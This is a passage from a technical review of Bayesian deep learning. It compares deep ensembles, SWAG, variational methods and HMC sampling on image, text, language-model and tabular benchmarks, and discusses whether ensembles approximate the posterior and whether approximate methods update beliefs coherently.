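| Method | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Log loss | Total variation from HMC | Accuracy, corrupted (%) | Log loss | Total variation from HMC |
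|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 92.5 | 0.296 | 0.172 | 68.9 | 1.494 | 0.390 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4 | 0.174 | 0.144 | 73.3 | 0.937 | 0.310 |
| SWAG | 92.1 | 0.250 | 0.130 | 69.6 | 0.927 | 0.277 |
| Ensemble of SWAG | 94.0 | 0.258 | 0.107 | 72.8 | 0.841 | 0.228 |
| MFVI | 89.8 | 0.387 | 0.161 | 58.4 | 2.413 | 0.353 |
| Ensemble of MFVI | 92.9 | 0.228 | 0.122 | 62.1 | 1.411 | 0.247 |
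| Ensemble of IVON | 88.1 | 0.388 | 0.107 | 65.7 | 0.998 | 0.224 |
| HMC | 90.3 | 0.320 | 0 | 59.2 | 1.225 | 0 |

On ordinary images, using SWAG for each member brought the ensemble closer to HMC but raised its log loss by nearly half. Its calibration error rose from 0.010 to 0.099, and all of that error was underconfidence. On the most corrupted images, the same change lowered the log loss. The IVON ensemble tied for closest to HMC on ordinary images but had the highest log loss in the table.

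Seligmann and colleagues conclude that a good approximation around a single peak matters most for fidelity, since SWAG alone is closer to HMC than the deep ensemble is when measured by total variation. On ordinary images, however, the ensemble agrees with HMC on the top class more often than SWAG does, at 92.3% against 91.0%.

The HMC reference is also a poor match for these networks. A single network classifies 92.5% of images correctly here, compared with 83.4% in the HMC study, which left out data augmentation. The newer networks probably used augmentation, since the settings for IVON include a correction for it. If so, the distances in the table partly reflect a difference between models, and HMC's lower accuracy is weak evidence of how exact inference would perform on the networks that beat it.

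Other work found that local uncertainty improves an ensemble when a sampler explores the area around each member without assuming a Gaussian. In *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) started Markov chains from trained networks with three hidden layers of 16 units to predict airfoil noise. A single chain of 1,000 samples predicted as well as an ensemble of 35 networks and took less time. Chains started from ten networks predicted better still. In *Towards E-Value Based Stopping Rules for Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, Sommer, Schulte and colleagues (2026) treat the improvement from sampling after training as established and ask how long to keep sampling.

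These results do not contradict the 2025 study. With a very small network and a small regression dataset, there is a lot of uncertainty around each solution, and a sampler can follow the posterior's actual shape. With pretrained models for tabular data, however, Hülskamp and colleagues got most of the gain from plain ensembles. Modelling local structure seems worthwhile when the data leave a lot of uncertainty and the approximation is good. Neither condition holds for a Gaussian around each member of a large image ensemble.

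### Fine-tuned networks

Few practitioners now train large networks from random weights. Most take a network already trained on a large general dataset and fine-tune it, meaning they continue training it on their own task. Seligmann and colleagues tested fine-tuning on WILDS, a collection of datasets whose test data differ from the training data in realistic ways, for example by including photographs from new locations or reviews by new customers.

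For image networks, ensembles perform much better than methods that cover one peak of the posterior. One task was to identify 182 animal species in photographs from automatic cameras at locations absent from the training set. The score was macro F1, which weights rare and common species equally.

| Method | Macro F1 | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.280 | 1.514 | 0.140 |
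| Deep ensemble of five | 0.312 | 1.068 | 0.019 |
| SWAG | 0.302 | 1.317 | 0.117 |
| Ensemble of SWAG | 0.337 | 1.009 | 0.033 |
| MFVI, last layer only | 0.282 | 1.543 | 0.097 |

Local uncertainty helped this ensemble but not the one tested on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The test data had shifted, so the result agrees with the 2025 study. Seligmann and colleagues describe the extra benefit, averaged over the image tasks, as small.

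Ensembles gave no benefit on two text tasks, detecting toxic comments and predicting the star rating of a review, which both used a small transformer called DistilBERT. The most accurate method was MFVI applied only to the last layer, which was unexpected because MFVI is among the weakest methods on most image benchmarks. Last-layer MFVI took about twice as long as ordinary training, while an ensemble of five takes five times as long.

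Seligmann and colleagues checked two possible explanations for MFVI's advantage. The first was that ordinary training used too much weight decay. Reducing it improved accuracy on the comments, but MFVI was still more accurate. The second was that MFVI gained from treating only the last layer as uncertain, but last-layer versions of SWAG and dropout were still clearly less accurate on the reviews. IVON, which fits the same kind of distribution with a different optimiser, also did worse than standard MFVI. The advantage therefore seems to come from how standard MFVI trains, and it is not evidence that a faithful posterior was responsible.

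They suspect that the ensembles failed because all members start from the same pretrained weights and end up at the same peak. Averaging them would then gain almost nothing. But shared starting weights cannot fully explain the failure, because the fine-tuned image networks also shared theirs, apart from a randomly initialised last layer, and their ensembles did well. Both text tasks used the same architecture, so the failure may be particular to DistilBERT.

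### Whether ensembles are Bayesian

Wilson and Izmailov argue that calling deep ensembles "non-Bayesian" is a mistake. Every inference method for neural networks is approximate, so methods should be judged by how closely they approximate the exact posterior predictive. Ensembles often do this better than methods labeled Bayesian. On this view, the success of ensembles supports Bayesian averaging.

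Wilson and Izmailov treat prediction as a numerical integration problem. With perhaps 10 to 100 networks, the goal is to find weight settings that lie in regions of high posterior probability and give different functions. These need not be posterior samples, which could be redundant. Separate SGD runs find such settings with little computation. Wilson and Izmailov also concede that a closer approximation to the posterior can hurt predictions when test inputs come from a different distribution, as in the corrupted-image experiments.

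A common objection is that ensembles combine models, whereas a Bayesian average expresses uncertainty about which single model is right and collapses onto one as data accumulate. Wilson and Izmailov reply that ensembles collapse too, because their members are all maxima of the same posterior. But an ensemble can also collapse before the data determine the weights. In linear regression with weight decay, the loss has one minimum, and every member converges to it. In the two-weight regression discussed earlier, the exact output variance on the input $(1,-1)$ is 2, because the data don't constrain that direction, but the ensemble's variance there is zero. The spread of an ensemble depends on how many solutions training can reach, which is only loosely related to how much the data leave undetermined.

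Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, make the relation precise by optimising over probability distributions on the weights instead of over the weights themselves. With the loss $L(w)$ that SGD lowers, the main idea is to minimise

$$F_T(q)=\mathbb{E}_q[L(w)]-T\,H(q),$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy, which is larger for more spread-out distributions. Up to a constant, $F_T(q)$ equals $T$ times the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior at temperature $T$, so that posterior is the minimiser. Moving a collection of networks steadily downhill on $F_T$ means moving each one according to

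$$dw=-\nabla L(w)\,dt+\sqrt{2T}\,dB_t ,$$

where $dB_t$ is random noise. At $T=1$ this is Langevin sampling from the exact posterior. At $T=0$ the noise disappears, each network descends the loss independently, and the procedure is the training of a deep ensemble.

The link therefore leaves out the noise, which is needed to make the result a posterior. Without noise, a network stays near the first posterior peak it reaches. Suppose the posterior has two peaks of equal height and one is ten times wider, so that it holds ten elevenths of the probability. If half of the random starts lead to each peak, the ensemble will weight them equally however many networks it contains. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* gives this failure to converge to the posterior as the reason ensembles are not Bayesian in the classical sense. Wilson and Izmailov would answer that SGD tends to find wide peaks, which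 reduces the mismatch but does not remove it.

Sommer and Rügamer state the restriction most firmly. They accept ensembles as valid approximations to the posterior only in special cases, for which they cite Wild and colleagues and a 2026 paper by Rügamer. Researchers have proposed several ways to obtain a stronger link, each with its own condition:

- Francesco D'Angelo and Vincent Fortuin added a repulsive force between the members in 2021, so that the whole collection tends towards the posterior. The members can then no longer train independently.
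- Anchored ensembles restore the prior's spread in directions that the data leave open. In the linear regression above, this would give the ensemble a positive variance on $(1,-1)$.
- *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) obtains exact posterior predictive samples for infinitely wide networks. Random network distillation trains one network to copy another with fixed random weights and treats the copying error as uncertainty. The match requires a specially constructed target network.
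- *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) keeps the ensemble as it is and changes the prior, which the data now determine.

The last proposal is easy to verify when the prior puts probability $1/K$ on each of the $K$ trained networks. If all of them fit the training data equally well, Bayes' rule leaves the weights at $1/K$, and the ensemble's average is the exact posterior predictive. If they are also the best possible fits, no other prior gives the data a higher marginal likelihood. But this prior is built from the training data, which the likelihood then uses again. The Bayesian label is also rather uninformative here, because the same argument would justify averaging any equally well-fitting networks.

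Deep ensembles can also be interpreted without a posterior over weights. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains their uncertainty in frequentist terms, through the bootstrap, which refits a model to resampled data to see how much the result varies.

More faithful ensembles have not reliably predicted better. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* reports that neither repulsive ensembles nor those of Wild and colleagues beat plain ones, despite their convergence guarantees. Seligmann and colleagues got a similar result with Stein variational gradient descent, which also makes the networks repel each other. On CIFAR-10 it was slightly closer to HMC than the plain ensemble was, but its log loss was worse, at 0.255 against 0.174. On the animal photographs it did no better than one network, perhaps because the repulsion pushed the members away from good pretrained weights. It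 was better calibrated than the plain ensemble when predicting wealth from satellite images.

Wilson and Izmailov are therefore right that the success of ensembles does not count against averaging over the posterior, at least in comparisons with MFVI. There is much less support for the stronger claim that ensembles succeed because they approximate the posterior predictive. Averaging can improve predictions without approximating it, and several methods closer to HMC predict worse than ensembles. In November 2026, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* still described deep ensembles as "hardly accepted as a Bayesian method".

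### One larger network instead of several

An ensemble of five networks has five times as many weights as one network, so a fair comparison is with a larger single network. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared ensembles with single networks of similar accuracy. The single networks matched the ensembles in uncertainty estimates and robustness to shifted data. An ensemble's performance on shifted data largely followed from its performance on ordinary data.

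Abe and colleagues also tested the popular idea that an ensemble's uncertainty is useful on unfamiliar inputs because its members disagree. They found that disagreement, however measured, contributed little of its own. It was high on the same inputs where a larger single network improved on a smaller one, which suggests that disagreement mostly indicates which inputs are hard for small networks.

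*Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) divides a given number of weights between networks and reports that, if the number is large enough, several thinner networks predict better than one wide network. This is compatible with the later finding by Abe and colleagues, who ask whether an ensemble offers anything beyond its accuracy. An ensemble can need fewer weights to reach a given accuracy even if a single network with the same accuracy is just as robust.

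The result of Abe and colleagues is a reason for caution about concluding that the benefits of deep ensembles come from covering several peaks of the posterior. If a single larger network gives the same benefits, covering several peaks is not the only way to get them.

### Why one trained network predicts well

A single network gains nothing from averaging, yet it often matches or beats approximate posteriors such as MFVI. One reason is that network architectures make simple functions more likely before training begins. Consider a unit that classifies an input by the sign of $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, with both weights drawn independently from the same Gaussian. Two of the eight ways to label the inputs $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ are impossible. The two that give every input the same label have a total probability of one half, compared with one quarter if the labels were chosen by coin flips. If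 $(1,0)$ has a positive label, $(1,1)$ is also positive with probability three quarters, so the architecture generalises from one example without averaging over a posterior.

Chris Mingard and colleagues tested a similar idea on real networks in 2021. They estimated how likely random weights are to produce each function that fits the training labels, and how often SGD ends at that function. The two probabilities correlated well over many orders of magnitude, and both favoured simple functions with low error. They concluded that the architecture is the main reason networks generalise, and that SGD has a smaller influence. They used fairly small classification problems and approximated the random-weight probabilities with a Gaussian process.

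The architecture's preference for simple functions also benefits exact inference, so it explains why ordinary training works but not why it would beat the posterior. The preference is not always helpful, either. Wenzel and colleagues found that random ResNet-20 networks assign almost every image to the same few classes. These functions are simple, but they reflect a bad belief about photographs.

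The posterior in Mingard's work contains only functions that classify all the training data correctly, so the result does not mean that an SGD solution is a typical draw from the posterior at T = 1. Individual samples from the long HMC runs fitted the training data less well than SGD solutions and predicted worse. SGD resembles sampling from a posterior that requires a good fit, and in that respect it is closer to sampling from a cold posterior.

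In 2017, Stephan Mandt, Matthew Hoffman and David Blei proposed a more local sense in which SGD is Bayesian. With a constant learning rate, SGD keeps moving around a minimum because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. They treated the loss near the minimum as quadratic and the gradient noise as Gaussian with constant covariance, and chose the learning rate that brings the distribution of the weights closest to the posterior.

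The limits of the match are visible one direction at a time. Let $h$ be the curvature of $L$ in some direction, so that the posterior variance is $1/h$. With $N$ training examples, batches of size $S$ and a learning rate $\eta$ on the average loss, SGD's variance in that direction is about

$$\frac{\eta\,c\,N}{2Sh},$$

where $c$ is the variance of the gradient from one example. The learning rate $\eta=2S/(cN)$ makes this equal to $1/h$, but $c$ usually differs between directions and there is only one learning rate. If the model is correct, $c$ is close to $h/N$, and SGD's variance becomes $\eta/(2S)$ in every direction. With $\eta=0.1$ and $S=128$ that is 0.0004. In a direction with curvature 50,000, the posterior variance is 0.00002, so SGD spreads about 20 times too widely. In a direction with curvature 50, the posterior variance is 0.02, and SGD's is about 50 times too small.

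The theory that stochastic gradient descent resembles posterior sampling describes the path of the weights over time, so it supports averaging networks along that path, as SWAG does. Practitioners usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of training and keep only the final weights, which removes most of the variation along the path. The resemblance to sampling is therefore a weak explanation for why a single network predicts well.

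Tuning is a more ordinary explanation. People have spent years adjusting learning rates, weight decay, augmentation and training length to improve ordinary training on held-out data, regardless of how well the results approximate a posterior. Bayesian methods often use a recipe designed for SGD and an untested prior. In the cold-posterior experiments on images, only the SGD baseline used a tuned weight decay.

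Where possible, Seligmann and colleagues used learning rates and training lengths that the WILDS creators had already tuned for ordinary training. For the Bayesian methods, they used the developers' standard settings and searched further only when results were unexpectedly bad. IVON often diverged when the prior was wide. For MFVI, they multiplied the KL penalty by 0.2 on several tasks because this improved the results. This approach is reasonable for a large benchmark and matches what a practitioner would do. The benchmark therefore measures how well each method works with moderate effort, and a narrow win for ordinary training may reflect how much tuning each method has received.

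## Larger networks: sampling, variational training and pretrained models for tables

Many of the comparisons so far used networks with fewer than a million weights, or approximations as coarse as MFVI. Researchers have since applied better samplers and optimisers to networks with millions of weights, and some argue that better inference now improves predictions. Sommer and Rügamer make the strongest claim, that sampling is about to supersede optimisation-based methods. In the results they collect, sampling mostly does better on log loss, but those results are weaker evidence that a more faithful posterior is the reason.

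### Chains that start from trained networks

Older samplers often got stuck in regions of weight space with low posterior probability. The newer procedure first trains a deep ensemble in the ordinary way, then starts a Markov chain from each member. After a warm-up period, each chain records perhaps 1,000 settings of the weights. Researchers call the result a Bayesian deep ensemble, and its prediction is the plain average of the predictions from all recorded settings across the chains.

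Sommer and Rügamer chose the following results as examples.

| Network | Weights sampled | Test | Comparison method | Score | Score with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | CIFAR-10, log-likelihood | Deep ensemble | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| | | CIFAR-10, accuracy | Deep ensemble | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Vision transformer | 22 million | Imagenette photographs, log-likelihood | Deep ensemble | −0.99 | −0.77 |
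| | | Imagenette, accuracy | Deep ensemble | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network | 73 million | CIFAR-10, log loss | Weight averaging | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| | | CIFAR-10, calibration error | Weight averaging | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3, a language model | 218 million of 8 billion | Detecting unfamiliar text | SGD | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| | | Loss on English text | SGD | 4.20 | 4.40 |

The comparison includes a deep ensemble for only the first two networks. Weight averaging combines weights from different points in one training run into a single network, and the SGD baseline is also a single network. Neither averages predictions, so almost any method that does would have an advantage over them.

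The ResNet-18 result is a modest improvement over a weak baseline. In Florian Seligmann's benchmark, an ensemble of much smaller ResNet-20 networks reached 94.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a log loss of 0.174. The two training recipes probably differ in data augmentation, so the sampled network may have the same disadvantage as the one in the 2021 HMC study. For the vision transformer, the accuracies are equal, so the whole gain is in the probabilities the method assigns to the classes. Rescaling the ensemble's outputs by one fitted constant might recover part of that gain, as it did for Kristiadi's last-layer models.

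The sampled Llama 3 model was good at detecting unfamiliar text but predicted ordinary English worse. The detection score is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar text gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 0.95 is very good. HMC on the ResNet-20 was similarly good at flagging unfamiliar images but bad at classifying corrupted ones.

Sommer and Rügamer aim for "a substantially better and more trustworthy approximation" and do not claim to sample the exact posterior. They advise against the accept-or-reject test in large networks because it rejects nearly every move. They argue that poor starting points and too few samples cause larger errors than the inexact steps do.

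### Fidelity or more averaging

A Bayesian deep ensemble of ten chains averages 10,000 networks, while an ordinary deep ensemble averages ten. The larger number of networks could by itself explain the gain, with no role for the posterior. Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* by giving the ordinary ensemble far more members. Airfoil is a regression task on aircraft-wing noise, and ionosphere is a classification task on radar signals.

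| Task | Method | Test log-likelihood | Error or accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | Deep ensemble of 125 | 0.03 | error 0.287 |
| | 10 chains | 0.77 | error 0.142 |
| Ionosphere | Deep ensemble of 8,000 | −0.29 | accuracy 91.5% |
| | 1 chain | −0.15 | accuracy 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10, small ResNet | Deep ensemble of 10 | −0.534 | accuracy 82.2% |
| | 10 chains | −0.515 | accuracy 82.7% |

The two methods used about the same computing time on airfoil, but on ionosphere the ensemble used nearly 1,000 times as much as the single chain. The number of networks does not explain the difference in performance, because the gain from averaging has almost levelled off by 125 members. The sampled networks must either predict better individually than the trained ones or disagree in more useful ways.

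Either effect could come from a more faithful posterior approximation or from longer training. The sampler runs for 50,000 tuning steps from each trained network, while the ensemble members stop training as soon as their validation score stops improving. In a related benchmark on airfoil, a single network trained for 10,000 passes through the data had an error of 0.237, compared with 0.269 for a ten-member ensemble, so the members had probably stopped too soon. Sampling had a lower error still, 0.184, so longer training is at most part of the explanation. A fair test would continue training the ensemble members without noise for as many steps as the sampler takes. It would also help to measure each method's distance from a reference posterior, which Kobialka and colleagues did not do.

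The ionosphere result is less impressive than it looks because the test set is small. The dataset has 351 examples, and the two accuracies correspond to 67 and 65 correct answers out of 71. Two extra confident mistakes, each giving the right class a probability of 0.01, would account for nearly all of the 0.138 gap in mean log-likelihood.

Sampling has only a small advantage on CIFAR-10, about 0.02 nats and half a percentage point, and takes 24% more computing time. Sommer and Rügamer's claim that sampling now takes about as long as the initial training is roughly right for this network, but each chain took 12 times as long as training one ensemble member on airfoil and 8 times as long on ionosphere.

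Kobialka and colleagues also found that predictions improve little after 10 to 20 chains, and took this as a sign that approximating the posterior is practical. But the same levelling-off would occur even if every chain sampled the wrong distribution, because averaging more than 10 to 20 independent predictors of any kind adds little.

### Why width may make sampling easier

The main subject of the paper is the shape of the posterior when a network has more hidden units than the task needs. In the simplest example, a linear network with $M$ hidden units multiplies its input by

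$$\beta=\sum_{m=1}^{M}u_m v_m ,$$

where $u_m$ and $v_m$ are the weights into and out of unit $m$. The data determine only $\beta$. With one unit, $u_1v_1$ must equal $\beta$, so the posterior lies along two separate curves, one with both signs flipped, and a sampler has trouble crossing between them. With many units, no single pair has to satisfy any constraint. If the data fix $\beta$ exactly and all weights have the same Gaussian prior, the covariance between $u_m$ and $v_m$ is $\beta/M$. For $\beta=1$ it falls from 1 with one unit to 0.01 with 100 units, and each weight viewed alone looks increasingly like a draw from the prior.

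A sampler is also less likely to get stuck in a wider network. If a ReLU network has one positive input, $M$ hidden units and symmetrically distributed weights, the probability that no hidden unit is active is $2^{-M}$, which is one in four with two units and one in 65,536 with 16. The gradient is zero when no unit is active. The proofs cover mainly fully connected ReLU networks, but sampled weights in convolutional networks showed similar shapes.

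A posterior that resembles the prior in many directions is easier to explore, but the random weights in those directions damaged HMC's predictions on corrupted images. Kobialka and colleagues scored their methods on held-out data from the same source as the training data, where this damage would not appear.

### Variational fine-tuning of language models

MFVI is hard to train, which partly explains its weak results on the image benchmarks. IVON, the optimiser behind the winning entry in the 2021 competition and the subject of a 2024 paper by Yuesong Shen and colleagues, removes much of that difficulty. It minimises

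$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\ell(w)]+\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the average training loss and $q$ is a mean-field Gaussian. At each step, IVON draws one set of weights from $q$, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the means and a running estimate $h$ of the loss curvature. The variance of each weight is then $1/(\lambda(h+\delta))$, where $\delta$ is the weight decay. The standard optimiser AdamW keeps a similar running quantity to scale its steps, so the variances come almost free.

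With $N$ training examples, the likelihood has temperature $N/\lambda$, so a value of $\lambda$ above $N$ gives a cold posterior.

*Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) applied IVON to language models with billions of weights. LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing its original weights and learning a small correction to some of the matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, and only these thin matrices have a distribution. The table shows averages over six sets of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions for Llama-3.2-3B, which has about three billion weights. BLoB is an earlier variational method for LoRA, and the Laplace approximation starts from the AdamW solution.

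| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5 | 0.187 | 1.74 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 80.8 | 0.133 | 0.80 |
| IVON, average of 10 samples | 80.7 | 0.101 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, mean weights only | 80.1 | 0.109 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, average of 10 samples | 78.4 | 0.054 | 0.52 |
| Laplace | 79.2 | 0.082 | 0.55 |

IVON reduced the log loss by 1.09, and 0.94 of that came from a single network at the mean weights, without averaging. Most of the benefit therefore comes from training with randomly perturbed weights. The methods that averaged over a posterior had better calibration and log loss, but only IVON kept its accuracy gain.

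The AdamW baseline was also very overconfident. The smallest dataset, WinoGrande-S, has 640 training questions with two options each, so 5,000 batches of eight go through it about 62 times. On this dataset, AdamW had a log loss of 3.27, whereas giving each option a probability of one half would score 0.69. IVON's ten-sample average scored 1.04 and the Laplace approximation 0.60. A baseline with fewer passes or rescaled outputs would have left much less room for improvement.

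These gains also do not come from the posterior at $T=1$. For WinoGrande-S, Cong and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 500,000, which corresponds to a likelihood temperature of about 0.001. They also set the 10% of LoRA weights with the largest variances to zero after training, and found that this improved calibration and sometimes accuracy. Removing these weights, which the data determine least, moves the distribution further from the posterior and has much the same effect as weight decay, which protects MAP networks from weights the data do not determine.

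Cooling the posterior further when predicting may also help. On college-level science questions unlike the training data, multiplying $\lambda$ by five raised average accuracy from 41.8% to 42.9% and barely changed log loss. The gain could be noise, since the standard errors for individual subjects were as large as two percentage points.

Averaging is more clearly useful when a model generates several answers and takes a vote. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, Cong and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model and drew 32 answers per problem. Voting gave the right answer on 66.9% of problems with AdamW, 68.3% with IVON's mean weights, and 68.7% with four models sampled from IVON's distribution. The advantage of sampling several models grew as the number of answers rose to 512.

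Drawing ten sets of weights means running the language model ten times for each question. Xiang, Li and Lu (2026), in *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters*, avoid this by treating only the last layer as uncertain. The model runs once to produce features, and only the last layer, which takes little compute, runs many times. They train the features and the last-layer distribution together by raising a lower bound on the ELBO, then refine the distribution's covariance with a Laplace approximation. They report better accuracy and calibration than earlier Bayesian fine-tuning methods on six benchmarks. As in Kristiadi's experiments, a more accurate posterior can help here because inference only has to handle a simple classifier on features. However, this posterior doesn't reflect uncertainty about the features.

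### Networks that output the posterior predictive

A prior-data fitted network (PFN) avoids computing a posterior over weights for each new dataset. Instead, it is pretrained on a very large number of synthetic datasets drawn from a chosen prior. It takes a whole training table plus one new row as input and outputs a probability distribution for that row's label. After pretraining, it makes predictions for a new table in a single pass. By the excess-loss identity, lowering the log loss on the synthetic datasets also moves the network's predictions towards the exact posterior predictive.

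Hülskamp and colleagues call the remaining divergence from the exact prediction the amortisation error. The other two parts of their split, introduced in the theory section, are context error, caused by having a finite table, and prior error, caused by real tables differing from the synthetic ones.

In the theory section's example, outcomes come from $\mathcal{N}(\theta,1)$, $\theta$ has a $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ prior and there are no observations. The context error is 0.35 nats, and a network that predicts $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ instead of $\mathcal{N}(0,2)$ adds an amortisation error of 0.15 nats. If $\theta$ in real problems follows $\mathcal{N}(0,4)$, the network's average distance from the true outcome distribution rises from 0.50 to 2.00 nats, and the extra 1.50 is prior error. Longer pretraining on the same prior targets only the amortisation error.

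To measure the amortisation error, Hülskamp and colleagues needed a prior for which they could sample the posterior. The priors behind current PFNs use random causal graphs with hidden variables, and their likelihood has no usable formula. So they replaced the rule that produces the labels with a small random network, which had four inputs, two hidden layers of 8 or 16 units, and weights drawn from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$. One version of the prior kept realistic input tables from an existing generator, and another used Gaussian inputs. To get a reference posterior for each task, they ran 24 chains starting from trained networks, each with 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps. They then trained PFNs from scratch on the same priors, using the architecture of TabICLv2, an openly available model for tables.

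The reference had a slightly lower average log loss than the PFN on 512 classification tasks for each width of the random network, with between 4 and 4,096 training rows. The model is correct here, so a lower expected log loss also means higher predictive fidelity. Despite the small average gap, the large PFN's divergence from the reference was 1.7 times that of a single chain at 64 rows and 5.5 times at 4,096 rows. At 4,096 rows, the PFN's prediction lay outside the range of all 24 chains for more than a third of the inputs. Both methods were well calibrated with 64 rows or more, so calibration did not reveal the difference.

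The gap also grew when the researchers multiplied the inputs by 1.5, 2 or 3, although the exact posterior predictive was still the target. A PFN is accurate mainly on inputs that were common in its pretraining. In regression tasks with little noise and many rows, the sampling reference's predictions became too wide, and the PFN predicted better. Hülskamp and colleagues attribute the excess width to giving every chain equal weight, a shortcut that the Bayesian deep ensembles above also use.

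### Averaging several table models

Separate pretraining runs of a PFN end at different weights. Hülskamp and colleagues found that more synthetic data steadily lowered the average loss but barely reduced the disagreement between runs. Beyond about 10,000 pretraining datasets, the share of test rows on which two small TabICLv2 networks predicted different classes fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%.

They therefore averaged over the weights in three ways and tested each on 30 real tabular classification datasets. The table shows each method's percentage improvement in test log-likelihood over its own baseline. The ensemble's baseline is its average member, IVON's is the single network at its mean weights, and the sampler's is the ensemble whose members were the starting points for its chains.

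| Network weights | Ensemble, 1,000 rows | IVON, 1,000 rows | Sampling, 1,000 rows | Ensemble, 10,000 rows | IVON, 10,000 rows | Sampling, 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 3.10 | 2.48 | 0.27 | 2.65 | −0.24 | 0.35 |
| 2 million | 2.89 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 2.56 | −0.04 | 0.42 |
| 7.5 million | 2.67 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 2.82 | −0.14 | 0.08 |
| 9 million | 1.69 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 1.81 | −0.06 | 0.32 |

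Plain ensembles gave most of the improvement. Sampling added at most another 0.42%, and IVON's averaging helped only for data tables of the size seen in pretraining. The results table shows the sampler that beat ensembles on the ResNet-18. A second sampler either barely moved from its starting point or made the predictions worse, despite an extensive search for settings.

This experiment does not test the posterior at $T=1$ either. With unlimited synthetic data, the posterior over the PFN's weights would concentrate on the best-fitting weights, so the researchers chose an artificial sample size to keep some spread. They also ran the samplers at a temperature of 0.01, after tuning. Samples from such a narrow distribution around a trained network predict almost the same thing, so there is little to gain from averaging them.

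The ensemble's gain persisted when Hülskamp and colleagues trained eight full-size networks of 27.5 million weights, each for about a quarter of the steps that the official TabICLv2 model received. The ensemble beat its average member on all 38 classification tables and all 13 regression tables in a public benchmark. On the benchmark's classification rating, single members scored between 1460 and 1514. The ensemble scored 1552 and the official model 1575, a difference within the margin of error. Four members gave about 85% of the eight-member gain. The $1-1/K$ rule for independent networks predicts 86%, so ordinary averaging explains the pattern without invoking a posterior.

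### Use in products

Wenzel and colleagues observed in 2020 that nobody had publicised an industrial deployment of a Bayesian neural network. In 2026 Sommer and Rügamer, who have good reason to point to successes, still described practical adoption of sampling as limited. They blame misconceptions about how much computation sampling needs, a lack of software for storing and serving the samples, and above all the computation needed for prediction. Each prediction runs every stored network, which can take up to 1,000 times as long as running a single network, even when ten processors share the work. They propose compressing the samples into a smaller set, or sampling only a small part of a large model.

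For language models, they consider the benefit unclear when the model writes free text, because many continuations are reasonable even if the model is certain about their probabilities. They see a better case when the model acts as a classifier, and propose uses such as automated triage and support for medical diagnosis, though they don't report any systems in use.

IVON is easier to adopt because predicting with its mean weights takes no more compute than running an ordinary network, but a user who keeps only the mean no longer averages over the posterior. PFNs also need one pass per prediction, and companies have begun to build them. Hülskamp and colleagues cite a 2026 technical report on Xiaomi-TabLDM, a table model that carries the name of the Chinese electronics company, as part of a fast-growing family. A technical report doesn't show that the model has been deployed, and such a model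 averages over possible explanations of the table while keeping its own weights fixed.

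## Tests of coherent belief updating, and what the case for Bayesian rationality supports

The experiments so far mostly fit a model once and score its predictions on held-out data. Exact Bayesian inference also determines how predictions change when more data arrive, which is a large part of its appeal. A method can do well on held-out data and still update its predictions in a way that no exact Bayesian would.

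### What exact updating guarantees

Suppose two batches of data arrive, $\mathcal{D}_1$ and then $\mathcal{D}_2$, and are independent given the weights. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D}_1,\mathcal{D}_2)\ \propto\ p(\mathcal{D}_2\mid w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D}_1)\ \propto\ p(\mathcal{D}_2\mid w)\,p(\mathcal{D}_1\mid w)\,p(w).$$

In exact Bayesian updating, the posterior from the first batch of data is the prior for the second. The final posterior is the same whether the batches arrive together or one at a time, in either order. Old data count as much as new data, so the model does not forget earlier batches.

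Predictions about future data must be consistent too:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D}_1)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_2\sim p(\cdot\mid\mathcal{D}_1)}\big[p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D}_1,\mathcal{D}_2)\big].$$

Suppose a model treats every probability of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely for a coin. It predicts heads on the next toss with probability 1/2. After seeing heads, its prediction for the following toss rises to 2/3, and after tails it falls to 1/3. The model considers these two outcomes equally likely, so its average updated prediction is still 1/2. This property is called predictive coherence or the martingale property. If a model lacks it, its predictions will shift on average, under its own forecast of the next observation, in a direction that can be calculated in advance.

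*Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) treats predictions about unseen data as the foundation of Bayesian inference. It relies on the mathematician Joseph Doob's result that simulating all the missing observations from the Bayesian predictive distribution, then computing the parameter from the completed data, gives a draw from the ordinary posterior.

### Where the approximations fail

In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025) tested whether approximate inference methods update beliefs coherently, using synthetic regression and real image classification. They found that variational inference, the Laplace approximation, SWAG and SGLD updated inconsistently, lost information from earlier data when data arrived in sequence, and violated predictive coherence.

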